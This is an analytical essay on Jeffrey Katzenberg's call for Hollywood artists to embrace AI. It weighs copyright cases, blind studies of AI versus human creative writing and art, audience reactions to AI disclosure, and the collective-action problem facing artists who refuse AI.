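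By September the Justice Department had filed a 20-page statement supporting OpenAI before Judge Stein. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) quotes the department's argument that requiring "paid licensing" would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage". *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the filing surprised the Copyright Office. The statement doesn't bind Stein, and it leaves room for the studios' strongest claims, because the department accepted that fair use may not cover what a model produces.

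The 400 failed to persuade the administration. Congress has not weakened the copyright statute, which is what they had literally asked for, but it rarely changes that statute quickly and might well have done nothing anyway. Katzenberg posted his letter advising artists to demand consent and pay about three weeks after the Justice Department argued in its filing that developers needed neither for training.

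### Who can use this power?

Copyright gives bargaining power mostly to studios, which own the films, can afford years of litigation, and have famous characters that a jury will recognise. Katzenberg is right that Hollywood can negotiate with AI companies, and it has been doing so, often during a lawsuit. Animators employed by the studios are not represented in these talks unless their union secures a place.

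Independent artists own their work, but no developer needs any particular one of them. Suppose a court required consent and a developer paid $1 billion for five billion pictures. Each picture would earn 20 cents, so an artist with 2,000 pictures online would get $400. She could refuse, but the developer could build a similar model from other people's pictures, and she might still lose clients to it.

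If Stein and the appeals courts decide that training is fair use, even the $400 disappears, although the studios would keep their claims over characters and their control of production files. If they decide it isn't, the studios will have far more to sell, and animators will have more reason to ask for a share. In their 2027 contract talks, animators could demand a fixed percentage of every AI licence and settlement, paid in cash. Cash matters because a share of Disney's deal with OpenAI would have been a share of warrants, and that partnership ended within four months.

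## Is human creativity beyond AI?

Most artists have little copyright to bargain with, so they need something else that studios and AI companies can't do without. Katzenberg thinks their creativity meets that need. In the letter, he contrasts reasoning, which AI can do, with creating, which he thinks only people can do. He writes that human creativity "has held audiences for a century", and Geo News reports his view that AI can't replicate or replace it on its own.

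Pearl thought the contrast was too obvious to need explaining. But Katzenberg's optimism also depends on the claim that software that can reason still can't create. That claim isn't obvious, and many AI researchers would deny it.

Katzenberg's comparison with *Luxo Jr.* suggests he means roughly that AI can now render the shadows, but only a person would think of giving a lamp a child. When Pixar showed the film to computer-graphics researchers in 1986, one of them, Jim Blinn, approached its director, John Lasseter, who expected a technical question about the shadows. Blinn asked whether the big lamp was the mother or the father.

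Researchers can test this claim. If he is right, people who don't know who made a story or picture should prefer the human one. AI's work should contain fewer new ideas, and should improve when a person supplies the idea. Models should be poor at picking the best of several versions. The gap between human and AI work should be greatest in feature films, which have to hold an audience for ninety minutes.

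### How researchers measure creativity

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and useful, or at least valuable to somebody. A random string of words doesn't qualify because it has no value, and neither does a perfect copy of *Shrek*, because it isn't new.

Many tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to find many different answers to an open question. A typical test asks people to list uses for a brick. The tester counts the answers and the kinds of answer, then judges how unusual and how detailed they are. *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which language models often beat people on such tests, though in a few studies the most creative people still did better. A model can list fifty uses for a brick in seconds, so a high score is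 weak evidence that it could write a film.

Other researchers ask people to judge finished work. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, several judges independently rate how creative each piece is, without a checklist, and the researchers average their scores. Some studies ask judges to choose between two pieces instead. The best tests are blind, because people may judge a work differently once they know AI made it.

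None of these methods can show whether a model has intentions or anything to express, which matters a great deal to some critics of machine creativity. But studios pay for the work itself, so blind ratings are more relevant to an artist's bargaining power.

### Writers against models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most thorough blind test of AI prose. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Three leading models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and an account of what should happen. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated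 general readers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI. No writer judged a pair that included their own work.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the contestants had to emulate. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into its author's prose. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

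| | Style, before fine-tuning | Quality, before fine-tuning | Style, after fine-tuning | Quality, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert readers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

(The researchers report odds ratios, which look more dramatic. Their figure of 8.16 for the experts' verdict on style after fine-tuning is equivalent to 74%. The percentages before fine-tuning come from converting their odds ratios in the same way.)

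The experts had disliked the AI passages partly because they sounded recognisably like AI and were dense with clichés. Detection software identified 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. The median cost of training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words was $81, whereas the human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a novel of that length. The AI text would still need a lot of editing to become a novel.

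General readers matter more than experts to a studio's income, and they slightly preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning. But they hardly agreed with one another, so their overall preference is an average of very different tastes. The researchers also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and a narrow majority, 54%, preferred the AI.

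The contest left out the part of writing that Katzenberg values most. Neither side started from a blank page, because the instructions specified the events and somebody else had already invented the voice. Imitation also favours a model trained on everything an author has published over a person working from 20 samples. Chakrabarty and colleagues rightly argue that choosing the words and framing the narrative still takes creativity, but the contest didn't require either side to think of a story worth telling.

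Studios, however, pay most animation artists to do much the same thing as the contestants. An animator on *Shrek 2* animated characters that other people had designed, in a style they had set, for a story they had written. If a similar result holds for drawings, a model trained on a studio's library could compete with that animator long before it could compete with the person who thought of the film.

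Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fair use should not cover a model fine-tuned on one author's books if people use it to imitate that author. Their results are the kind of market evidence that Judge Chhabria found missing when a group of authors sued Meta.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same contest, so its similar results are not independent evidence. It adds interviews with the expert writers, some of whom had an identity crisis and doubted their own taste after learning that they had preferred the AI's writing. This is awkward for Katzenberg, who thinks taste is much of what artists have to offer.

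### Scripts and pictures

People did better in two tests that more closely resembled film work. One, in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), used scripts for short dramas, serials that people watch on their phones. The AI system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, drew on a library of writing techniques it had learned from novels. Five readers compared its scripts with human originals without knowing which was which. They chose the human script 47 times and the AI script 21 times, with seven ties.

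The one professional screenwriter among the five readers chose the AI script in nine of 15 pairs, while the other four chose it only 12 times in 60. Someone choosing at random would pick the AI script at least nine times in 15 about 30% of the time, so this doesn't prove that the screenwriter preferred it. The test was small, and two of the readers helped write the paper. They had an interest in the AI doing well, which makes the human scripts' win a little more convincing.

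In a study of pictures, Rondini and colleagues showed abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people, who imagined what the shapes might become and drew some of their ideas. A version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on the human drawings, then made pictures from the same shapes, sometimes with one of the human ideas included in its instructions. The researchers asked 255 people to rate the pictures without telling them who or what had made each one.

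The artists had the highest combined creativity score, 0.42 points above the non-artists and 0.97 above the model working without a human idea. With a human idea, the model closed nearly half of its gap with the artists and scored about the same as the non-artists.

This is good evidence for Katzenberg's view that the idea matters and has to come from outside the image generator, but it doesn't prove that the idea has to come from a person. Stable Diffusion's developers designed it to follow descriptions, and the version in this experiment dates from 2023. A newer system could use a language model to think of the idea before drawing it, which this experiment didn't test.

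Blind tests of film writing are scarce. One dataset used in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) contains 60 film synopses of about 80 words each, half written by a small language model and half adapted from sources such as Wikipedia. It includes more than 24,000 ratings, but none of the raters was an expert, the human synopses weren't by professional writers, and an 80-word synopsis is closer to a blurb than to a screenplay. The paper's main argument is that differences among readers help explain why studies of AI fiction disagree. The gap between expert and general readers in the contest over authors' styles is consistent with that argument.

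### Better stories, but more alike

Katzenberg promises new forms of storytelling as well as more films, so it matters whether AI stories differ from each other. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares stories made by groups of six people with stories made by GPT-4 Turbo. In each group, one person planned the story, another wrote it, and four more reviewed and revised it in two rounds, much as a studio develops a screenplay. For the AI stories, GPT-4 Turbo did all six jobs. Raters who didn't know how each story was made gave the AI stories an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the human ones 4.35.

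The human stories varied far more than the AI stories. The researchers used software that represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculated how much stories written from the same prompt differed. The average difference was 0.53 for people and 0.19 for the AI. From one prompt, two separate AI chains both wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. A person given that prompt largely ignored it and wrote about a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person made the man an AI becoming conscious for the first time, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

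That revision was unusually successful, but it illustrates a general difference. People often cut parts of a story or turned them into something else, while the AI mostly paraphrased and elaborated on what was already there.

The researchers then put people into one role in otherwise automated chains. When a person made the plan, the finished stories were as creative as the all-AI ones but more varied, even though the model wrote and revised them. When people did the revising, the stories also became more varied, but their ratings fell. This supports Katzenberg's emphasis on the blank page. It also shows that a studio might need few people for the planning, because each of these stories used one human planner, while an all-human story used six contributors.

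The human writers were online workers who received $3.25 for about 20 minutes, so the ratings don't show that AI writes better stories than professionals. GPT-4 Turbo was nearly three years old when the paper appeared, and a newer model might produce better or more varied stories.

Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser that found a similar trade-off when AI only helped writers. Stories by writers who received ideas from AI were rated more creative, but resembled each other more. Each writer therefore has a reason to accept the help even if readers end up with less variety. A streaming service ordering hundreds of programmes a year would probably notice the similarity, though a producer choosing a single script might never see it.

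Some of the sameness may come from how companies train chatbots. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) analyses 1,389 very short stories by models at different stages of training and finds that a model's writing becomes more predictable after post-training, when developers teach it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answer people like. A company might be able to get stranger stories by training its model differently, so today's sameness is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

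### Mathematical proofs and research tasks

People who share Katzenberg's view often add that AI only recombines what it has learned. This has become very hard to maintain in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. In October, an internal Claude model found the core of a method for solving a standard logic problem faster than many computer scientists had assumed was possible. It did so with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

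These results are new and valuable, so they count as creative by the usual definition. They fit Katzenberg's description of creativity better than most films do, because a proof is a single right answer where there was none. A model may have found them by combining known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too.

It is much less clear that the same ability will produce good films. Developers can let a model try thousands of approaches to a proof and train it on the ones that work, because a computer can check them, but no program can reliably check whether a joke is funny or an ending is moving. Developers can train a model on people's ratings instead, but the model may then learn to write what most people find acceptable.

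Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found that AI models have weaknesses in work that is harder to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and no model met its standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

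That last weakness would matter in a studio, where somebody has to notice when a shot still isn't quite right. Rondini and colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-4o rate drawings. It gave higher scores than people did and rated the AI drawings about as highly as the human ones. If models are poor judges of open-ended work, a director or supervising animator has an advantage even over a model that draws well.

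But Epoch's tasks involved research and analysis, so they are only indirect evidence about film. A model's taste may also be better than its writing suggests. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, post-training made models write more predictably but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. A developer might therefore get better stories by generating many drafts and having a model choose among them, provided the model chooses well.

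### From 450 words to ninety minutes

A 450-word passage takes about two minutes to read. The script of a ninety-minute film is many times longer, and its parts depend on each other. A writer can produce excellent paragraphs and still fail to make those parts work together. In *Toy Story*, Woody's jealousy has to lead to Buzz's fall from the window, turn the other toys against Woody, and make the friendship at the end worth waiting for.

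Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models could not yet balance plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without help, but they thought models would eventually be able to. *Fabula* (2026) reports that writers who had worked with earlier models complained of repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext and predictable, moralising endings. Most of these faults are harder to overlook in a film than in a paragraph, though *Fabula* adds that newer models seem to be improving.

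The existing AI feature films don't test whether AI can tell a long story by itself. *Hell Grind* had a largely human script, and a director and about 30 other people spent a year on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. If audiences love either film, that will confirm Katzenberg's existing belief that people can make good films with AI.

AI film festivals provide the same kind of evidence. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI didn’t ruin these films. It made them possible*, describes going to one expecting slop, or careless AI content, and being surprised by how much humanity was on the screen. Her reaction counts against the idea that using AI removes feeling from a film, but it doesn't show that the feeling came from the software, since people made the films and other people picked them.

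Films shown at AI festivals are heavily selected. Runway's 2025 festival, one of the best known, chose ten finalists from about 6,000 entries. Those ten can show what a talented person can do with AI, but they reveal very little about the rest. Runway also has a reason to show its own video models at their best. Its top prize went to Jacob Adler's *Total Pixel Space*, a short film about how many digital pictures could exist. The number is finite but unimaginably large, and almost all of the pictures would look like static, so someone still has to find the few worth seeing.

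A better test would compare a dozen feature scripts by professional writers with a dozen by current models, with no human editing of the AI scripts. Producers could read the scripts, and audiences could then watch rough animated versions, without either group knowing who wrote them. Twelve scripts on each side would also give some idea of how much the AI's stories resembled one another. The test would be expensive, but Katzenberg's new studio could learn a good deal from even a small version.

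### A fact, a lead or a hope?

If Katzenberg means that AI can't create, he is wrong, and AI's work in mathematics is enough to show it. He is probably right for now if he means that people are still better at conceiving a feature film and recognising when it works, although the evidence comes mostly from short tests and older models. Nobody has yet shown that a model can, without human help, write a feature that audiences would choose over a good one written by a person.

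Katzenberg's belief that this lead will last is unproven. In the contest over authors' styles, the experts' clear preference for human prose disappeared after the AI received some inexpensive extra training. Training AI to invent a story may prove much harder than training it to imitate a voice, but no experiment so far has shown how much harder it is or how long it will stay that way.

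## Does refusing AI lead to irrelevance?

Katzenberg warned that "to resist technology is to risk irrelevance". The most natural reading is that an artist who refuses to use AI could lose work to colleagues who use it, even if people remain better than AI at conceiving films. But Katzenberg was writing to all of Hollywood, and irrelevance would mean something different for an artist, a studio and the film industry.

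| Who refuses | What irrelevance would mean | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| An artist | Nobody hires her | Artists who refuse AI lose work faster than similar artists who use it |
| A studio | It loses its audience, or its films cost too much | Its films earn less, or cost far more, than comparable films made with AI |
| The industry | Viewers spend their time elsewhere | Audiences shrink fastest where film-makers avoid AI |

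The warning fits best when resistance means declining to use AI. Writers and actors who resisted by striking returned to work with better contracts.

### What an AI label does to a story

A studio that refuses AI gives up some savings, but it may gain if audiences think less of work made with AI. Psychologists call this the disclosure effect. They usually test it by giving readers the same story and telling only some of them that AI wrote it, so a difference in the average ratings must come from the label.

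Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, report 16 such experiments with 27,491 people. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes the researchers' attempts to eliminate the penalty. They used poems and prose, and stories about people, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge logic rather than art, had others read articles about how capable AI was, and gave the software a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty.

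Readers rated stories 6.2% lower on average when they thought AI wrote them, according to *The authenticity penalty*. The effect was small but persistent, reaching statistical significance in 14 of the 16 experiments. It averaged 0.24 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 57% of the time a randomly chosen reader who thinks a person wrote the story will rate it above one who thinks AI did, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

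Readers marked a story down as much when they heard that the writer had used AI as a tool as when they heard that AI had written it alone. This is awkward for film-makers who use AI under close human control. The framework that Rushfield helped to draft assumes that the difference between the two uses matters. It may matter more in film, where audiences have long accepted computer effects.

Haverals and Martin (2025) found a similar bias with better prose. Their paper, *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident in dozens of ways. Labeling a text as human-written raised people's preference for it by 13.7 percentage points, and AI models acting as judges had the same bias.

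The bias also works in reverse. In an experiment with unlabelled pictures, *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to credit the ones they liked to human artists, whatever their real source. A viewer who loves an AI-made scene is therefore more likely to assume a person made it, and may feel cheated on learning that AI did.

### Would audiences pay less?

Low ratings don't reduce a studio's revenue if people still buy tickets. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 Americans and a story GPT-4 wrote in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told only half the readers that AI had written it. Halfway through, they stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The researchers then picked a price at random and held readers to their answers,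 so nobody had a reason to exaggerate.

The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, slightly more than in the larger study. But the two groups spent about the same time reading, and both offered about 18 cents on average, with a difference of only 0.2 cents. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even they offered no less for the AI story.

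This is a useful warning against assuming that people will act on their stated principles, but the experiment could have missed a small effect. A rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher, so the lower ratings would predict a fall in offers of only about 1.3 cents. With 654 people, the researchers couldn't rule out a fall that small. Their readers had also already started the story and may have wanted to finish it. People buy a cinema ticket before seeing the film, so a label could influence them more.

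Suppose a film would bring its studio $200 million, and using AI openly reduced that by 6.2%, the same as the average fall in ratings, or $12.4 million. Ratings aren't revenue, so this is only an illustration. If AI had cut the budget from $100 million to $46 million, the studio would still be far ahead, but if it had saved only $5 million on concept art, the studio would have done better to refuse it. The disclosure effect can protect a studio that refuses AI while the savings are modest, but probably not if they become as large as Katzenberg predicts.

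The evidence from video is mixed. MediaScience, which tests advertisements, tried four kinds of AI label and found that none hurt a video ad's performance, according to TV Technology's *Study*. Lau explains in *This Video Was Made by AI* that disclosure can increase engagement with short social media videos even as it lowers viewers' opinion of their quality. Viewers pay for neither, and people who click on a video out of curiosity might not buy a $15 movie ticket.

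### What viewers told pollsters in 2026

American audiences object much more to AI actors than to AI animation. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) found that more people were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI being used for sound effects (by 11 points), visual effects (10), animation (7) and dubbing (2). People were most uncomfortable with digital replicas or synthetic performers replacing actors. About a third of people didn't mind either way.

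This is bad news for animators, whose union contracts already protect them less than actors' contracts do. Many viewers would object if a studio replaced a famous actor with a synthetic one, but they might not notice if it replaced the people who animated the crowd in the background.

Disapproval also doesn't always change what people watch. In a survey by the National Research Group (NRG), a film research company, 56% said AI actors would never be as good as human ones, and 7% said they already were. Nearly three in five thought it unacceptable for a studio to release a film whose script AI wrote from scratch. Yet for every kind of entertainment in the survey, the largest group said AI would make no difference to their interest, TheWrap reports.

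Young people disagree sharply about AI in entertainment. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) found that, in every medium, people aged 13 to 17 were more likely to be attracted than put off by AI. Those aged 18 to 24 were much more negative, with a gap of 58 points between the two groups for films and television with AI scripts. Katzenberg could hope that the teenagers will keep their enthusiasm, but they may become warier when they start looking for jobs. In July, Fortune (2026) cited a Gallup finding that 43% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought it was a good time to find a job, down from 75% in 2022.

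NRG's later figures for Gen Z, roughly people born between 1997 and 2012, seem contradictory too. Nearly two-thirds thought it unacceptable to create main characters with AI, but 39% had some interest in films with AI elements, a higher share than among older generations. *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*, an article on the Russian film site Фильм Про, reports these numbers and includes an explanation from Fred Grinstein of Machine Cinema, a group for film-makers who use AI. He thinks people naturally distrust a technology when its promoters tell them to get on board or be left behind, which is more or less what Katzenberg does in his most quoted sentence.

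### How films with AI have fared

In summer 2026 the horror director Eli Roth admitted using generative AI in *Ice Cream Man*, which includes a cartoon sequence in the style of Fleischer Studios, the makers of *Betty Boop*. A 22-year-old viewer told Cheng (2026), in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, that he had spotted the AI himself and found it "really off-putting". People on social media attacked Roth, but Donaldson (2026) clearly disliked the film anyway in *Of Course Eli Roth Used AI For His Terrible New Film*, so it is hard to know how much harm the AI did.

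*Late Night with the Devil*, a 2024 horror film, did well despite a similar row. It used three AI-generated pictures between scenes, and some people called for a boycott and organised bad reviews. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that the film broke its distributor's opening-weekend record and kept a 97% approval rating from critics, and repeats analysts' view that the row had "zero effect". That view is too strong, because nobody knows what the film would have earned without the row. The film's success does show that a small, visible use of AI need not ruin a film that people like, though not how they would react to AI in every shot.

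Steven Soderbergh took a more interesting risk with *John Lennon: The Last Interview* by mixing archive material with AI-generated video in a documentary, a form that depends on viewers trusting its pictures. Woods praises him for experimenting in a film that a person still controls, but that is a judgement of his method, not evidence of how audiences responded. Soderbergh is also hard to place on either side of Katzenberg's warning, because he uses AI openly but joined a court brief arguing that AI companies could feasibly pay for their training data.

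*Gods Don't Give Gifts* should be a better test because its publicity doesn't hide the AI, but it opened too recently to have useful sales figures.

Music is a larger test of whether audiences choose AI work when it is plentiful. In spring 2026 the streaming service Deezer found that about 44% of the tracks uploaded each day were AI-generated, but they accounted for less than 3% of listening. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that Deezer considered most of those plays fraudulent, probably the work of bots. By June more than half of new uploads were AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*. Musicians who refused AI had therefore lost very few real listeners to it on Deezer. However, most human songs also get few plays, and a studio would promote an AI film far more heavily than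 anyone promotes a song made in thirty seconds.

All of these cases leave out film-makers who use AI and keep quiet. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) sets out their incentives in a simple model. If viewers value a work at *v*, they value it at *fv* when they know about the AI, where *f* is a fraction. If they catch the creator hiding it, they value it at *fkv*, where the second fraction, *k*, is the penalty for dishonesty. With a chance *p* of getting caught, hiding pays when

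(1 − *p*) + *pfk* > *f*

With invented values of 0.94 for *f* and 0.8 for *k*, film-makers do better by hiding their use of AI whenever the chance of discovery is below about 24%. Even a small disclosure effect may therefore make them secretive, particularly about routine work that viewers would struggle to spot.

### Films that advertise doing without AI

Some film-makers have turned refusal into a selling point. The closing credits of the 2024 horror film *Heretic* state that nobody used generative AI to make it. Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus*, which began in November 2025, has a credit saying that humans made it. James Cameron told interviewers that his *Avatar* films use no generative AI, although he sits on the board of Stability AI, which makes image generators.

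All three found large audiences, but they had well-known stars or directors, and viewers see a line in the closing credits after they have already watched the film. The label may do more for the crew's pride than for sales. It would become less believable if film-makers could easily hide their use of AI, so a studio that wanted to charge more for human-made films would probably need someone independent to verify the claim.

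Award rules have given people who refuse AI little advantage. For the Oscars held in March 2026, the Academy said that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances, but that voters should consider how central a person was to the creative work. A year earlier, Adrien Brody had won best actor for *The Brutalist*, whose makers had used AI to improve his Hungarian pronunciation. The Grammys are stricter in that only human creators have been able to win since 2023, but a musician can still enter a song made partly with AI.

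### What the record summer shows

Ticket sales in the summer of 2026 are evidence against the view that Hollywood is fading. Linehan (2026), in *Of course Hollywood is dying. It’s been dying for nearly 80 years*, sets record box office revenue against the claim that AI threatens the industry's survival. American and Canadian cinemas took $4.61 billion between 1 May and 31 August, more than in any summer except 2013, according to AP (2026). Other reporters called it the best summer ever, but the ranking depends on which dates are counted. In September, Fortune (2026) noted that the 2026 season lasted 130 days, a week longer than the comparable season in 2013.

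The record was only for summer revenue. By mid-August cinemas had sold 547.1 million tickets that year, 31% fewer than by the same point in 2019. Higher prices made up much of the difference. Shapiro (2026), in *THE WHOLE MOVIE*, calculates that ticket prices have risen by 128% since 2000. Analysts thought cinemas might take $10 billion in all of 2026, which would be 16% below the 2018 record of $11.9 billion (Palmeri and Buckley, 2025, *Cinemas exit slow 2025 as ‘Stranger Things’ heads to big screen*).

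The summer's box office also relied heavily on two films, which together earned roughly a third of the total. *Spider-Man: Brand New Day* had earned $923 million in North America and Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* had earned $589 million when No Film School published *Inside Hollywood’s Biggest Summer Box Office Ever*.

Viewers began going elsewhere well before video models were any good. Shapiro puts summer ticket sales 40% below their 2010 level and 32% below 2019, which means they had already fallen by about 12% by 2019. Streaming and the pandemic explain the decline better than any reluctance to use AI. The revenue figures don't separate films by how much AI their makers used, and the biggest hits were in production before the newest tools existed. The figures show that expensive films made mostly by established methods can still fill cinemas, but not that artists are getting work.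 Film production jobs had fallen by more than a third since 2022.

### Can an artist afford to refuse?

The warning is most plausible for employed artists. Disney's contract lets the studio require its animation artists to use AI, so an artist who refuses is turning down an assignment. The directors' union has negotiated a programme to teach its members AI skills, which suggests it expects employers to want those skills. But the workers who told Otis College they hid their use of AI evidently thought it safer to appear not to use it.

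Counting how many animation job advertisements ask for AI skills every six months would provide better evidence than any of this. It would also help to know whether employers turn away good artists who lack those skills or only list them. Many prompting skills take weeks to learn, while drawing takes years, so an artist who refuses AI now could probably catch up later. A student choosing what to study may have more to lose from a wrong guess.

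Famous artists can refuse AI more safely than others. Nolan kept shooting on film after most directors had switched to digital cameras, and he shot *The Odyssey* entirely on IMAX film. Hayao Miyazaki's largely hand-drawn *The Boy and the Heron* won an Oscar in 2024, nearly thirty years after *Toy Story*, the first fully computer-animated feature. Katzenberg could fairly reply that studios won't wait for a junior animator the way audiences wait for Miyazaki, but irrelevance would then depend more on bargaining power than on attitude.

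Artists who use AI can also lose the respect of colleagues. When a Pixar co-founder took a role at an AI video company in August 2026, the reaction was so angry that Foley (2026) asked, in *Pixar co-founder's new AI role is reigniting animation's biggest debate*, whether the move was a "huge knife in the back" for animation. A Pixar founder can live with that anger, but a freelance storyboard artist gets much of her work through friends and would have to weigh their anger against the jobs AI might bring her.

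### Reasons to refuse, and to use it

Many artists would refuse AI even if they lost work as a result. Some refuse because they care about craft. An animator who draws a walk twenty times learns how weight moves through a body, and often finds a better idea on the way. If a model generates the walk, she may get a good shot without learning anything. Others don't want to profit from a model trained on other artists' drawings without permission. Still others refuse out of solidarity with the colleagues whose work the model would do.

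Training a model only on licensed work would resolve the objection about consent, but the model could still displace just as many colleagues. A tool that only removed noise from a picture would raise few objections. An artist can therefore refuse some uses of AI and accept others, which Katzenberg's sentence doesn't allow for.

Lang reports that Katzenberg thinks refusing AI altogether wastes effort that artists could spend on getting better terms. Woods makes a more artistic case, worrying that Hollywood will "confuse protecting artists with preventing experimentation". He recalls that Harmony Korine combined AI with thermal imagery in *Aggro Dr1ft* and called it "just another layer". An artist who never tries the tools can't find out what they might add to her work, and her criticism of them will be less convincing.

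But Woods doesn't think refusing AI leads to irrelevance. He writes that the future of film "will not be determined by which studio adopts AI first", because audiences will still come for good stories. If he is right, cost is the main risk for a studio that tells good stories without AI.

### When thousands refuse together

Suppose that refusing AI costs each artist an average of $20,000 in lost work, and that if enough of them refused, the studios would agree to terms worth $30,000 to every artist, including those who had kept working. If all of them refused and won, they would each be $10,000 better off on average.

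Each artist still has a reason to let the others refuse. She gets the $30,000 and loses nothing if enough colleagues refuse without her, and her sacrifice is wasted if too few do. Refusing pays only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that her own decision will be the one that makes the studios give in, which is almost impossible in a group of thousands. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone can act sensibly and still end up without terms they would all have paid for.

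Unions exist largely to solve this problem. Members vote before they strike, so nobody has to go first, and a strike fund supports those who can least afford to lose pay. The musicians who stopped recording in 1942 won their fund from the record companies because nearly all of them stopped at once. Nolan also depended on other people to keep shooting on film. Kodak nearly stopped making cinema film in 2014, until he, Quentin Tarantino and other directors persuaded the studios to promise to keep buying it. Without that promise, Nolan might have had no film to shoot on, however firmly he refused digital cameras.

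Under American law, refusing only to use AI is riskier for employees than going on strike. Employers can't fire people for striking lawfully over pay and conditions, though they can sometimes hire permanent replacements. The law generally doesn't protect employees who keep working but refuse certain tasks. Disney's animators therefore can't safely keep working while refusing as a group to use the video model. They would have to win the right to refuse in their contract, or strike once it expires in July 2027. Freelancers have even fewer options, because those who run their own businesses could break competition law by agreeing with each other to turn down AI work.

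Katzenberg's warning is therefore fairly accurate for an artist who refuses alone, and it could be partly self-fulfilling. An artist who expects all her colleagues to start using AI soon has less reason to hold out with them, and the studios have less reason to offer any of them better terms.
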